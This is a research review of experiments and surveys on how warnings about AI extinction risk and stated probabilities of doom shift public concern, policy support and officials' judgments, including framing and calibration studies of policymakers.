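Researchers have tested many kinds of warnings about AI on the public, from a single sentence to an evening with the co-author of a book about extinction. Most made people somewhat more concerned or raised their estimates of the danger. The effect on policy support is harder to establish, and nobody seems to have tested whether citing a higher probability of extinction increases that support. The best evidence on that question comes from laboratory studies of small personal risks. The rest of the evidence is about AI itself.

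### Arguments with and without replies

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

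In the main poll of 500 participants, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the mean estimate of 24% and the median of 11%. The poll is also weak evidence of any effect, because if people had changed their answers at random, a split at least as uneven as 100 up and 75 down would have occurred about 6% of the time.

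One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from last at raising their risk estimates. They may have been agreeing that AI will make a lot of music. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Campaigners who ask people which message they find most compelling may therefore learn little about which one changes their beliefs.

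In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from two later polls, and estimates rose on average. The organizers didn't randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so something else about the polls might explain the reversal. But the pattern resembles the result of the asbestos experiment, in which a rebuttal eliminated the effect of a risk comparison. Readers of news about AI usually see arguments on both sides. For example, many who saw Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 also read claims that it was marketing.

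How people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the polls, suggests that the buttons for "below 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers most often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to the same spot. A before-and-after study that uses sliders will therefore record some people as changing their minds when they had not.

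The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, although advocates use it constantly. Participants read that experts give extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". A commenter on the post pointed out that many participants already had a higher number in mind, so 5% gave them a reason to lower it. If readers moved a fifth of the way toward the experts' figure, someone who started at 24% would drop to about 20%, while someone who started at 1% would rise to 1.8%. Citing ESPAI's median as a warning may therefore reassure a large part of the audience.

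### From one sentence to a whole evening

Reading a single sentence about AI's benefits or dangers has little effect on support for AI. In the survey experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some Americans read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

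Full articles have larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some participants read a mock news story of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. On seven-point scales, the story about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The story about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 but didn't reduce support for regulation.

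This experiment doesn't show how readers would react to a p(doom), because its alarming story dealt with matters such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but had no equivalent way to remove careless people from the control group, so the groups may have differed in attentiveness as well as in what they had read.

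The risk story changed opinions of the technology about three times as much as it changed support for regulation, possibly because most people already favor regulation, which leaves less room for an increase. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, found support for oversight under several wordings of the question.

The longest intervention was a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised questions and counterarguments with him for 35 minutes before the audience joined in. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.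 Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
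| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible because newcomers have more to learn from a talk. But attendees described their prior knowledge only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds may have been more inclined to say they had known little. The drop among experts is based on only two people.

These results also come from a very unusual audience: people who spent an evening at a talk with that title, and whose estimates were already far above the public's. They were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which would push estimates up. The answer options might also have pushed estimates up, since only one was below 5%. There was no control group, and attendees who had just heard Soares make his case knew which answer would please him. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, although he and Kestin are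 open about most of these problems.

An earlier study of the American and Dutch public, described in *Paper Summary*, also lacked a control group. Every participant received the same material on existential risk, so researchers can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of being asked the same question twice.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), AI experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four texts. The texts were a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a control, a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that any of the texts caused the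 increase.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If the result is right, though, it complicates the pattern from Harvard, because a short text barely changed the views of people who knew AI but were new to the safety arguments. Most of Field's experts knew little about AI safety research, and 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation.

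### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

The messages that raise concern about AI can differ from those that raise support for a particular law. In one survey experiment, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about catastrophic AI risk, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce it, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. After reading it, 9% of people rated existential risk 7 out of 7, the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's.

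Reading any of the three articles about the risk increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that hope increases support more than fear does.

People who read the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would be effective, and they found the article more credible. The frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. A pause may appeal to anyone who is scared, while support for a new agency also requires some confidence that the agency could do its job. But the researcher wrote only one article for each emotion, so the articles may have differed in other ways that affected the results. The study, a master's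 dissertation, also tested many outcomes, so a few of its findings are likely due to chance.

Research on health campaigns fits this explanation. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples totaling more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the danger. This finding may apply less strongly to AI, because a voter can't personally make AI safe the way a smoker can quit. If it does apply, Hubinger's post, which gave a high estimate but no plan, would have been better at raising fear than at building support for any particular remedy.

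*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a nationally representative American survey conducted in 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

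These are correlations. Someone who dislikes technology companies may, for that reason, both consider AI dangerous and favor a ban. In that case, a warning that raised their risk estimate wouldn't change their view of the ban. The results on trust do suggest why the same warning could affect two readers' policy views differently. A person who believes the warning but expects the government to respond badly has little reason to want a new law.

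### Would people rather hear about jobs?

Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about extinction less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first overall and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

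A ranking of this kind can't show whether any message works. The message about extinction could come last and still raise support for regulation nearly as much as the messages above it, and one message would come first even if none had any effect. People also found the decoy message about music compelling without becoming more worried about AI. Participants in the researchers' focus groups likewise cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

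The ranking also depends on how well written each message was. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist, did so badly that it dragged down the theme's average. With only three messages per theme, better writing might have changed the order.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction fails to mobilize people because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The first reason rests on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview. But Many Labs 4, a large replication project published in 2022, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, and their results support the strategy they recommend. But they also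 want to prevent catastrophe, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction look like a weak message.

Their point about personal connection has some experimental support. In a study led by Tabi Ward, *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Some stories followed a single victim, and others used statistics to describe the same problem. Every story increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

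The most compelling story in Ward's experiment was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only one set in an imagined future. Writers can therefore make a future danger like human extinction vivid by inventing a victim, even though it has no real ones yet. But readers may then worry about the invented scene rather than the actual probability.

Campaigners can also combine themes. In its focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious found that the most persuasive story began with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the break-in at Hugging Face, and then to a future catastrophe. This order worked with liberal and conservative men and women. The result is best treated as a promising idea, because the firm was looking for an effective message and did not measure policy support against a control group.

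The order may help because it answers a common objection. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined why a minority of Americans reject the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. Their most common reason was that other problems matter more, and many of them said other threats were more imminent. Another 23% did not accept that AI would cause extinction. A higher probability estimate might sway the second group, but it would not by itself answer people who think the danger is too distant to be a priority.

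### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long worried that, because attention is limited, warnings about extinction might make people care less about biased algorithms or misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

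The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. The first two rows use a five-point scale and the last two a ten-point scale.

| Belief | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | −0.42 | +0.11 |

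Only the increase in the first row was statistically significant both times after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The main sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the last row, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about present harms. The first two rows suggest that a warning about one danger of AI may slightly increase concern about others. But institutions have limited time. A legislature with one afternoon for a hearing on AI, for example, has to choose its witnesses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes individuals from institutions, noting that the experiments don't show what happens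 to institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the distraction argument into steps. In one form, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more investment doesn't necessarily leave less attention for existing harms. Surveys of the public can't settle these questions, which would require studying hearings, budgets and laws over time.

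### From an answer in a survey to a letter to Congress

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people said minutes after reading something. Hoes and Gilardi also invited some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they don't give the result in the main text of their article. Interventions usually change behavior less than they change intentions. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments, many of them about health, and found that interventions that changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behavior by only 0.36. The AI experiments mostly found much smaller effects to begin with, so a one-point rise in p(doom) may produce no extra letters to Congress.

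Little is known about how long the effects on AI opinions last. Kestin surveyed his audience only on the night, and Field lists the lack of a later survey among his study's limitations. On topics such as taxes and infrastructure, Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby found in 2018 that a single newspaper opinion piece could shift readers' views on a policy by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that much of the shift remained a month later. Opinions about AI may be less stable, since people are likely to meet new and conflicting claims about it every week.

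Warnings about AI can also lower trust in science and journalism. The risk article in the May 2024 experiment lowered readers' trust in science by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. In an online experiment with 658 Dutch participants, an alarming article about AI-generated disinformation reduced trust in journalism. If warnings about extinction do the same, a campaign could weaken trust in the experts and reporters it relies on.

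### Would 20% persuade more people than 1%?

None of this shows whether the size of the probability matters. In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named people's tendency to overlook probabilities when they are afraid "probability neglect." He and Zeckhauser later argued that fear has this effect, which suggests that a reader might react to 20% much as they would to 1%.

Sunstein drew on experiments that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. In one, students said how much they would pay to avoid either a chance of losing $20 or a chance of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median amounts were as follows:

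| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as high (second column), people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. Sunstein ran a similar test with law students, asking what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for one in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both risks.

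Later work gives this idea mixed support. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite film star. Only 30% chose the kiss when both prizes were certain, but 65% did when each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, repeated this choice with about 7,000 people and found a very small difference in the opposite direction. It tested an attractive prize, not a frightening harm, so it casts doubt on the general theory but doesn't directly contradict the result for shocks.

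Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz found in 2014 that people neglected probabilities when choosing between medicines with unpleasant side effects. Participants looked at the probabilities less often than when they chose between equivalent losses of money. But emotion may not be the reason. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply $20 by 1% but have no obvious way to multiply an electric shock, or even an ordinary object, by 1%. On this account, people would be fairly insensitive to the probability of extinction even if they felt no emotion about it, because extinction has no dollar value to multiply.

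When people consider several probabilities at once, they do think the number matters. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. According to the preprint, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, people thought the chance would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to become society's highest priority. They already wanted society to spend far more on preventing it.

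News reports of a 20% risk may not produce more support than reports of a 5% risk, even though these answers suggest they would. People who name the probability at which an issue becomes the top priority compare different probabilities in their heads, while a newspaper reader usually sees only one figure. Like the people who saw a single dictionary in Hsee's experiment, that reader may have no sense of whether the figure is high.

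Equal support for a law among people told that the risk of extinction is 1% and people told it is 20% wouldn't prove that they neglect probability. If a reader thinks that extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the law, and that the law would halve the risk, the law is worth having at any risk above 0.2%. This reader could reasonably support it at 1%, 5% and 20% alike.

The highest cost readers would accept would show whether they take probability into account. A reader who does should accept costs up to 5 times those of the proposed law at a 1% risk, 25 times at 5%, and 100 times at 20%. A reader who neglects probability would name about the same limit for all three.

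### An experiment on the number itself

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read different probabilities of extinction from AI and then measured their support for policy, though such a test would be fairly simple to run. The closest evidence comes from the AI Impacts polls, in which the expert argument did poorly, but everyone who read that argument saw the same 5% figure.

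Researchers could randomly assign participants to five groups. One would read nothing about AI, another would read a short warning without a number, and the other three would read the same warning with a probability of 1%, 5% or 20%. All four warnings would have to give the same event, deadline and description of the speaker. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could quote real answers to ESPAI. That survey had thousands of respondents, so they could look for individual AI researchers who gave each figure. They could also keep the survey's full wording, including "severe disempowerment".

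Participants would then estimate the risk and say how worried they were and whether they supported specific measures, such as mandatory safety tests or a pause. The researchers should also ask what drawbacks people would accept, for example how many years' delay in new medicines, since this could distinguish neglect from reasonable indifference. To measure action as well as opinion, they could offer to send a letter to each participant's representative, or let people donate part of their payment to a group campaigning for or against regulation.

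People's earlier beliefs matter too, because a 5% risk is reassuring to someone who expected 24%. Asking for an estimate just before the warning would give participants an anchor, so the researchers should collect it in a separate survey a few weeks earlier. If people average the new figure with their own, the 1% version will lower most estimates, and the 20% version will raise any that started below 20%. Comparing these groups with the one that read no number would show whether a figure adds to the effect of a frightening sentence.

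To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each. If 30% drop out before a follow-up survey a month later, the study would have to start with about 2,240 per group, or 11,200 across five groups, which is close to the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments. Many participants will already have heard of Hubinger's 10% figure. Researchers should ask about this only at the end, so that the question doesn't remind participants of the figure before they give their other answers.

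## Do policymakers react differently from the public?

No one appears to have published an experiment that gave policymakers different versions of an AI extinction estimate. But researchers have run such experiments on politicians, aid officials and military officers using other risks, including a disease outbreak and a hostage rescue. In most of them, wording affected officials about as much as it affected other people.

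### Four thousand saved or eight thousand dead

In the standard test of gain and loss framing, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, gave a version of it to staff of the World Bank and of the Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. A new disease was expected to infect 12,000 people, and health authorities had to choose a treatment. Some of the staff read this description:

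- Treatment 1 will save 4,000 people.
- Treatment 2 has a 1/3 chance of saving all 12,000 and a 2/3 chance of saving no one.

The others read about deaths. With Treatment 1, 8,000 people will die. With Treatment 2, there is a 1/3 chance that no one will die and a 2/3 chance that all 12,000 will. Treatment 2 saves 4,000 people on average (1/3 × 12,000), the same number that Treatment 1 saves for certain. Whether or not people dislike gambling with lives, they should make the same choice under both descriptions.

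In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave a similar problem to citizens and serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The table also includes the students in Tversky and Kahneman's original 1981 experiment.

| Who answered | Number | Chose the gamble when reading about lives saved | Chose the gamble when reading about deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
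| Politicians | 154 | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| Citizens of the same countries | 1,557 | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| World Bank and DfID staff | 2,591 | 22% | 65% | 43 points |
| Students, 1981 | 307 | 28% | 78% | 50 points |

The wording moved politicians slightly more than citizens, but with only 154 politicians the difference could easily be due to chance. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports a shift of 45 points among Canadian politicians, 42 among Belgians and 16 among Israelis, though only 29 Israelis took part. Some politicians saw a version designed to make them feel more accountable for their choice, and they gambled about as often as the rest.

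The gap among the aid staff may come partly from missing information. The "saved" version didn't state that the other 8,000 people would die, so some readers may have assumed that many of them would recover. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson found in 2013 that the effect persisted among members of the public when the wording specified exact numbers.

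Other studies of politicians had similar findings, though they disagree about whether politicians are less susceptible than other people. Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007), in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, concluded that framing effects don't disappear with expertise, although an earlier abstract of the paper describes the politicians as more rational than students. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament departed from consistent choice in the same direction as other people, but somewhat less. These politicians also seemed to judge gains and losses more by votes than by policy. A minister may therefore see a popular AI law as a gain and an unpopular one as a loss, regardless of how either would affect the risk of extinction.

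Officials rarely decide alone, but discussion did not reduce the effect of wording when Banuri and colleagues tested 81 DfID economists at a staff retreat. In the morning, when the economists answered individually, those who read about deaths were 17 percentage points more likely to gamble than those who read the other wording. In the afternoon they discussed the same question in pairs, and the gap became slightly larger. The test was small, and both members of each pair had read the same wording, so neither could point out the alternative. A committee that hears from opposing witnesses might be less swayed by wording.

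A debate about pausing AI development could involve the same framing. An opponent can describe a pause as a certain loss of new medicines, and continued development as a chance to lose nothing. A supporter can describe the pause as keeping everyone alive, and continued development as a gamble with lives people already have. If the outbreak results carry over, the opponent's wording would make officials more willing to gamble. But the researchers deliberately gave both treatments the same average outcome, whereas many legislators will think that either pausing or continuing is clearly better. The lottery experiments with "1 in 20" suggest that wording has less influence on people with a strong reason to prefer one option.

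### A raid that is "likely" to succeed

National security officials often resist putting numbers on their judgments because they fear that decision makers will mistake a guess for science and act too quickly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this fear on 407 officials at two American military colleges, mostly officers at about the rank of colonel. The officials read fictional proposals, such as a hostage rescue. Some saw the intelligence estimates in words, for example that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, while others saw numbers, such as "65 percent". They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

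At one college, the 199 participants considered only one scenario, a hostage rescue with middling odds. Support for the raid averaged 5.3 when the estimates were in words and 4.5 when they were in numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The numbers made these officers more cautious, although critics had feared the opposite.

At the other college, 208 participants considered the same hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid to a partner, with good, middling or poor odds. Numbers lowered their support by only 0.1 points on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But for the hostage rescue with middling odds, numbers lowered their support by 0.9 points, close to the 0.8 at the first college and the 1.0 among members of the public who took the survey online. So the effect seems to depend more on the proposal than on whether the reader is an official.

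The researchers replaced each word with a number near the middle of its official range. An officer who takes "likely" to mean 75% would learn from "65 percent" that the odds are worse than they sounded. Some of the added caution may therefore have come from correcting a misunderstanding, which would be a good reason to use numbers but wouldn't strictly be a framing effect.

In the hostage scenario, the probabilities helped officers judge whether a raid would work. An extinction estimate gives the probability of a disaster that might happen whether or not policymakers act, and "acting" could mean passing a law or allowing a company to train a larger model. A legislator who reads "10%" instead of "a serious risk" may well want more information before deciding, but the experiment can't show whether they would delay the law or the model in the meantime.

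### How good are officials' own probabilities?

A minister who distrusts Hubinger's 10% estimate may use their own instead, so it matters how well officials judge probabilities. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were factual, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

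Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as overconfident. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better on their own questions. Events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials' statements.

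Friedman also calculated each official's Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities they gave and the truth. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers "50%" to every question scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them scored worse than 0.25. Statements they considered more likely were true more often, so they knew something about the subjects, but they were far too confident in their answers.

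Some officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read this (lower is better). The reading helped, but these officials would still have done better by answering "50%" every time.

These results suggest that a minister's gut feeling about AI is a poor substitute for an expert's estimate, even an untested one. They don't justify raising a 10% extinction estimate to 32%, because many of the survey's statements were true, unlike predictions of human extinction. The officials also answered quickly and without staff. It is less clear whether asking officials for words instead of numbers would help. Friedman and colleagues found in 2017 that estimating probabilities as numbers made people more overconfident, but the larger 2025 study found no meaningful difference.

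### Would a margin of error help?

Estimates of extinction risk are very uncertain, and a careful adviser would tell a minister so. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested whether people in government and development agencies use information about uncertainty. Of the 400 participants, 21% were policymakers, mostly program officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much an aid program would raise school enrollment, saw hypothetical study results and then estimated again. The results were either better or worse than the participant had expected, and came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

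Under a standard rule, a person whose first estimate is *m* should move to *m* + *k*(*y* − *m*) after seeing a study's result, *y*. The weight *k* is *v*/(*v* + *s*), where *v* is the variance of the person's belief and *s* is the variance of the study's result. Suppose an official expects enrollment to rise by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, so *v* is 4. A study then finds a rise of 4 points.

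| Standard error of the study | *s* | *k* | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (precise) | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3.6 points |
| 4 points (imprecise) | 16 | 4/20 = 0.2 | 2.4 points |

The official should revise their estimate four times as much after the precise study. Participants paid less attention to precision than this rule requires, and they also revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect a program to work almost 10% better than the evidence justified, and to give a range of plausible effects that was 31% too narrow. Policymakers showed these biases about as much as researchers did, but with only about 80 policymakers, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Policymakers also began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, despite knowing less about the programs.

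Telling people a study's sample size worked better than giving them the equivalent confidence interval. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) reports that sample size also mattered to mayors and other officials in an experiment involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They were willing to pay for research findings and valued larger studies more. The experiment also measured real decisions. When the researchers told mayors that reminder letters had been shown to improve tax collection, the share of municipalities using such letters rose by about 10 percentage points.

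American officials also responded to the quality of evidence in an experiment described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*. Researchers showed 232 elected local officials either strong or weak evidence for policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from multiple studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a single small study or a news story, had almost no effect.

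This reliance on sample size could mislead officials about AI. The tax experiment measured whether the letters worked, whereas the 2023 ESPAI collected the opinions of the 2,778 researchers who responded. If they are all guessing, surveying ten times as many would only give a more precise average of guesses. An adviser who tells a minister "2,778 researchers gave a median of 5%" should therefore add that the 5% describes opinion.

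The tendency to favor good news might also affect how officials respond to conflicting estimates. If it applies to AI, a minister who expects a 5% risk would move further toward an expert who says 1% than toward one who says 9%. This is a guess, because the participants judged hypothetical aid programs, and good news meant only that more children would enroll in school. A minister who has campaigned for AI safety might be more willing to believe the higher number.

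### Is it safe to generalize from voters to officials?

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. Of 162 effects, only 19 (12%) differed significantly between the two groups after he corrected for the number of tests. This seems to justify using the many experiments on the public to predict how officials would react.

This argument has a weakness, because if a change of wording affects nobody, the two groups will look alike even if they would react differently to a change that matters. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, removed 23 effects that weren't suitable tests and combined similar ones. The groups then differed in 23% of cases. They differed on 43% of the 28 effects that had clearly changed the public's answers, and on 63%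 of the 30 that had clearly changed the elites' answers.

Those last two figures probably overstate the difference. If cases are selected because one group reacted strongly, some of those strong reactions will be due to chance, which makes the other group look more different than it is. Guntermann and Lenz caution that the numbers are small, but they make a good case that Kertzer's 12% is too low to be reassuring.

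The results that carry over best to policymakers are those that researchers have reproduced with officials, such as gain and loss framing. Evidence for the 1-in-X effect, the severity effect and the effects of plane-crash comparisons still comes mainly from studies of patients, students and online volunteers. A senator would probably also see "1 in 10" as slightly larger than "10%", since nothing about the job obviously protects against this effect, but that is an assumption.

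### What local officials thought of AI in 2022 and 2023

The largest body of evidence on American officials' views of AI is now old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 a year later, after its release.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
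|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The extinction warnings of 2023 can't be the explanation, because the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction at the end of May, when the second survey was already under way. By then, officials had been reading about ChatGPT for six months. Most of them were worried about more immediate problems, with 83% expecting more surveillance and 69% expecting more misinformation.

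Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms from AI, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of specific measures, such as auditing hiring systems for bias. If this pattern also holds for extinction, two legislators persuaded that the risk is 10% could still vote differently.

Across the two surveys, 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. People who know little about a subject might depend more on how an adviser words the risk. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make AI policy in the next few years, so they had little reason to study it, unlike members of Congress who sit on technology committees.

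More recent research covers people who resemble policymakers but don't hold office. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between hypothetical sets of AI rules. People generally preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. "Elite" respondents, meaning highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers, shared this preference, but less strongly. They were also more inclined than others to want governments rather than technology firms in charge. If officials think like other people of their class, they may need a somewhat stronger case for safety than the average voter. But officials also answer to voters, and an anonymous survey of professionals can't measure how that affects their judgment.

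### Extinction estimates in the official record

Extinction estimates have reached legislatures and government reports several times since 2023, often without all the details needed to interpret them. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI risk and asked the participants for their p(doom) without specifying an event or a deadline. A participant worried about extinction this decade could therefore have given the same number as one worried about a slow loss of human control.

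A 2024 report that the State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI was more specific about time. Gladstone asked people at leading AI labs for the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. It stated the time frame and warned that the estimates were informal and probably biased, but it didn't name the people who gave them, and "global and irreversible effects" could include many disasters short of extinction. CNN's headline about the report used another of the report's phrases, "extinction-level" threat. Readers who combined the headline with the percentages could have wrongly concluded that lab employees saw up to a 20% chance of extinction within the year.

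The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described the likelihood of existential risks in words rather than numbers. Its 2024 report on large language models judged it "almost certain" that these risks would not materialize within three years, and "highly likely not within the next decade". On the British government's official scale, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, which leaves a 10% to 20% chance that they would materialize within the decade. That is the same range as Hinton's, over a shorter period than he was usually giving at the time. The committee almost certainly didn't mean to agree with him, since it went on to warn against letting such fears distract from more immediate risks. A peer who looked up the scale would have come away with a very different impression from one who read the sentence casually.

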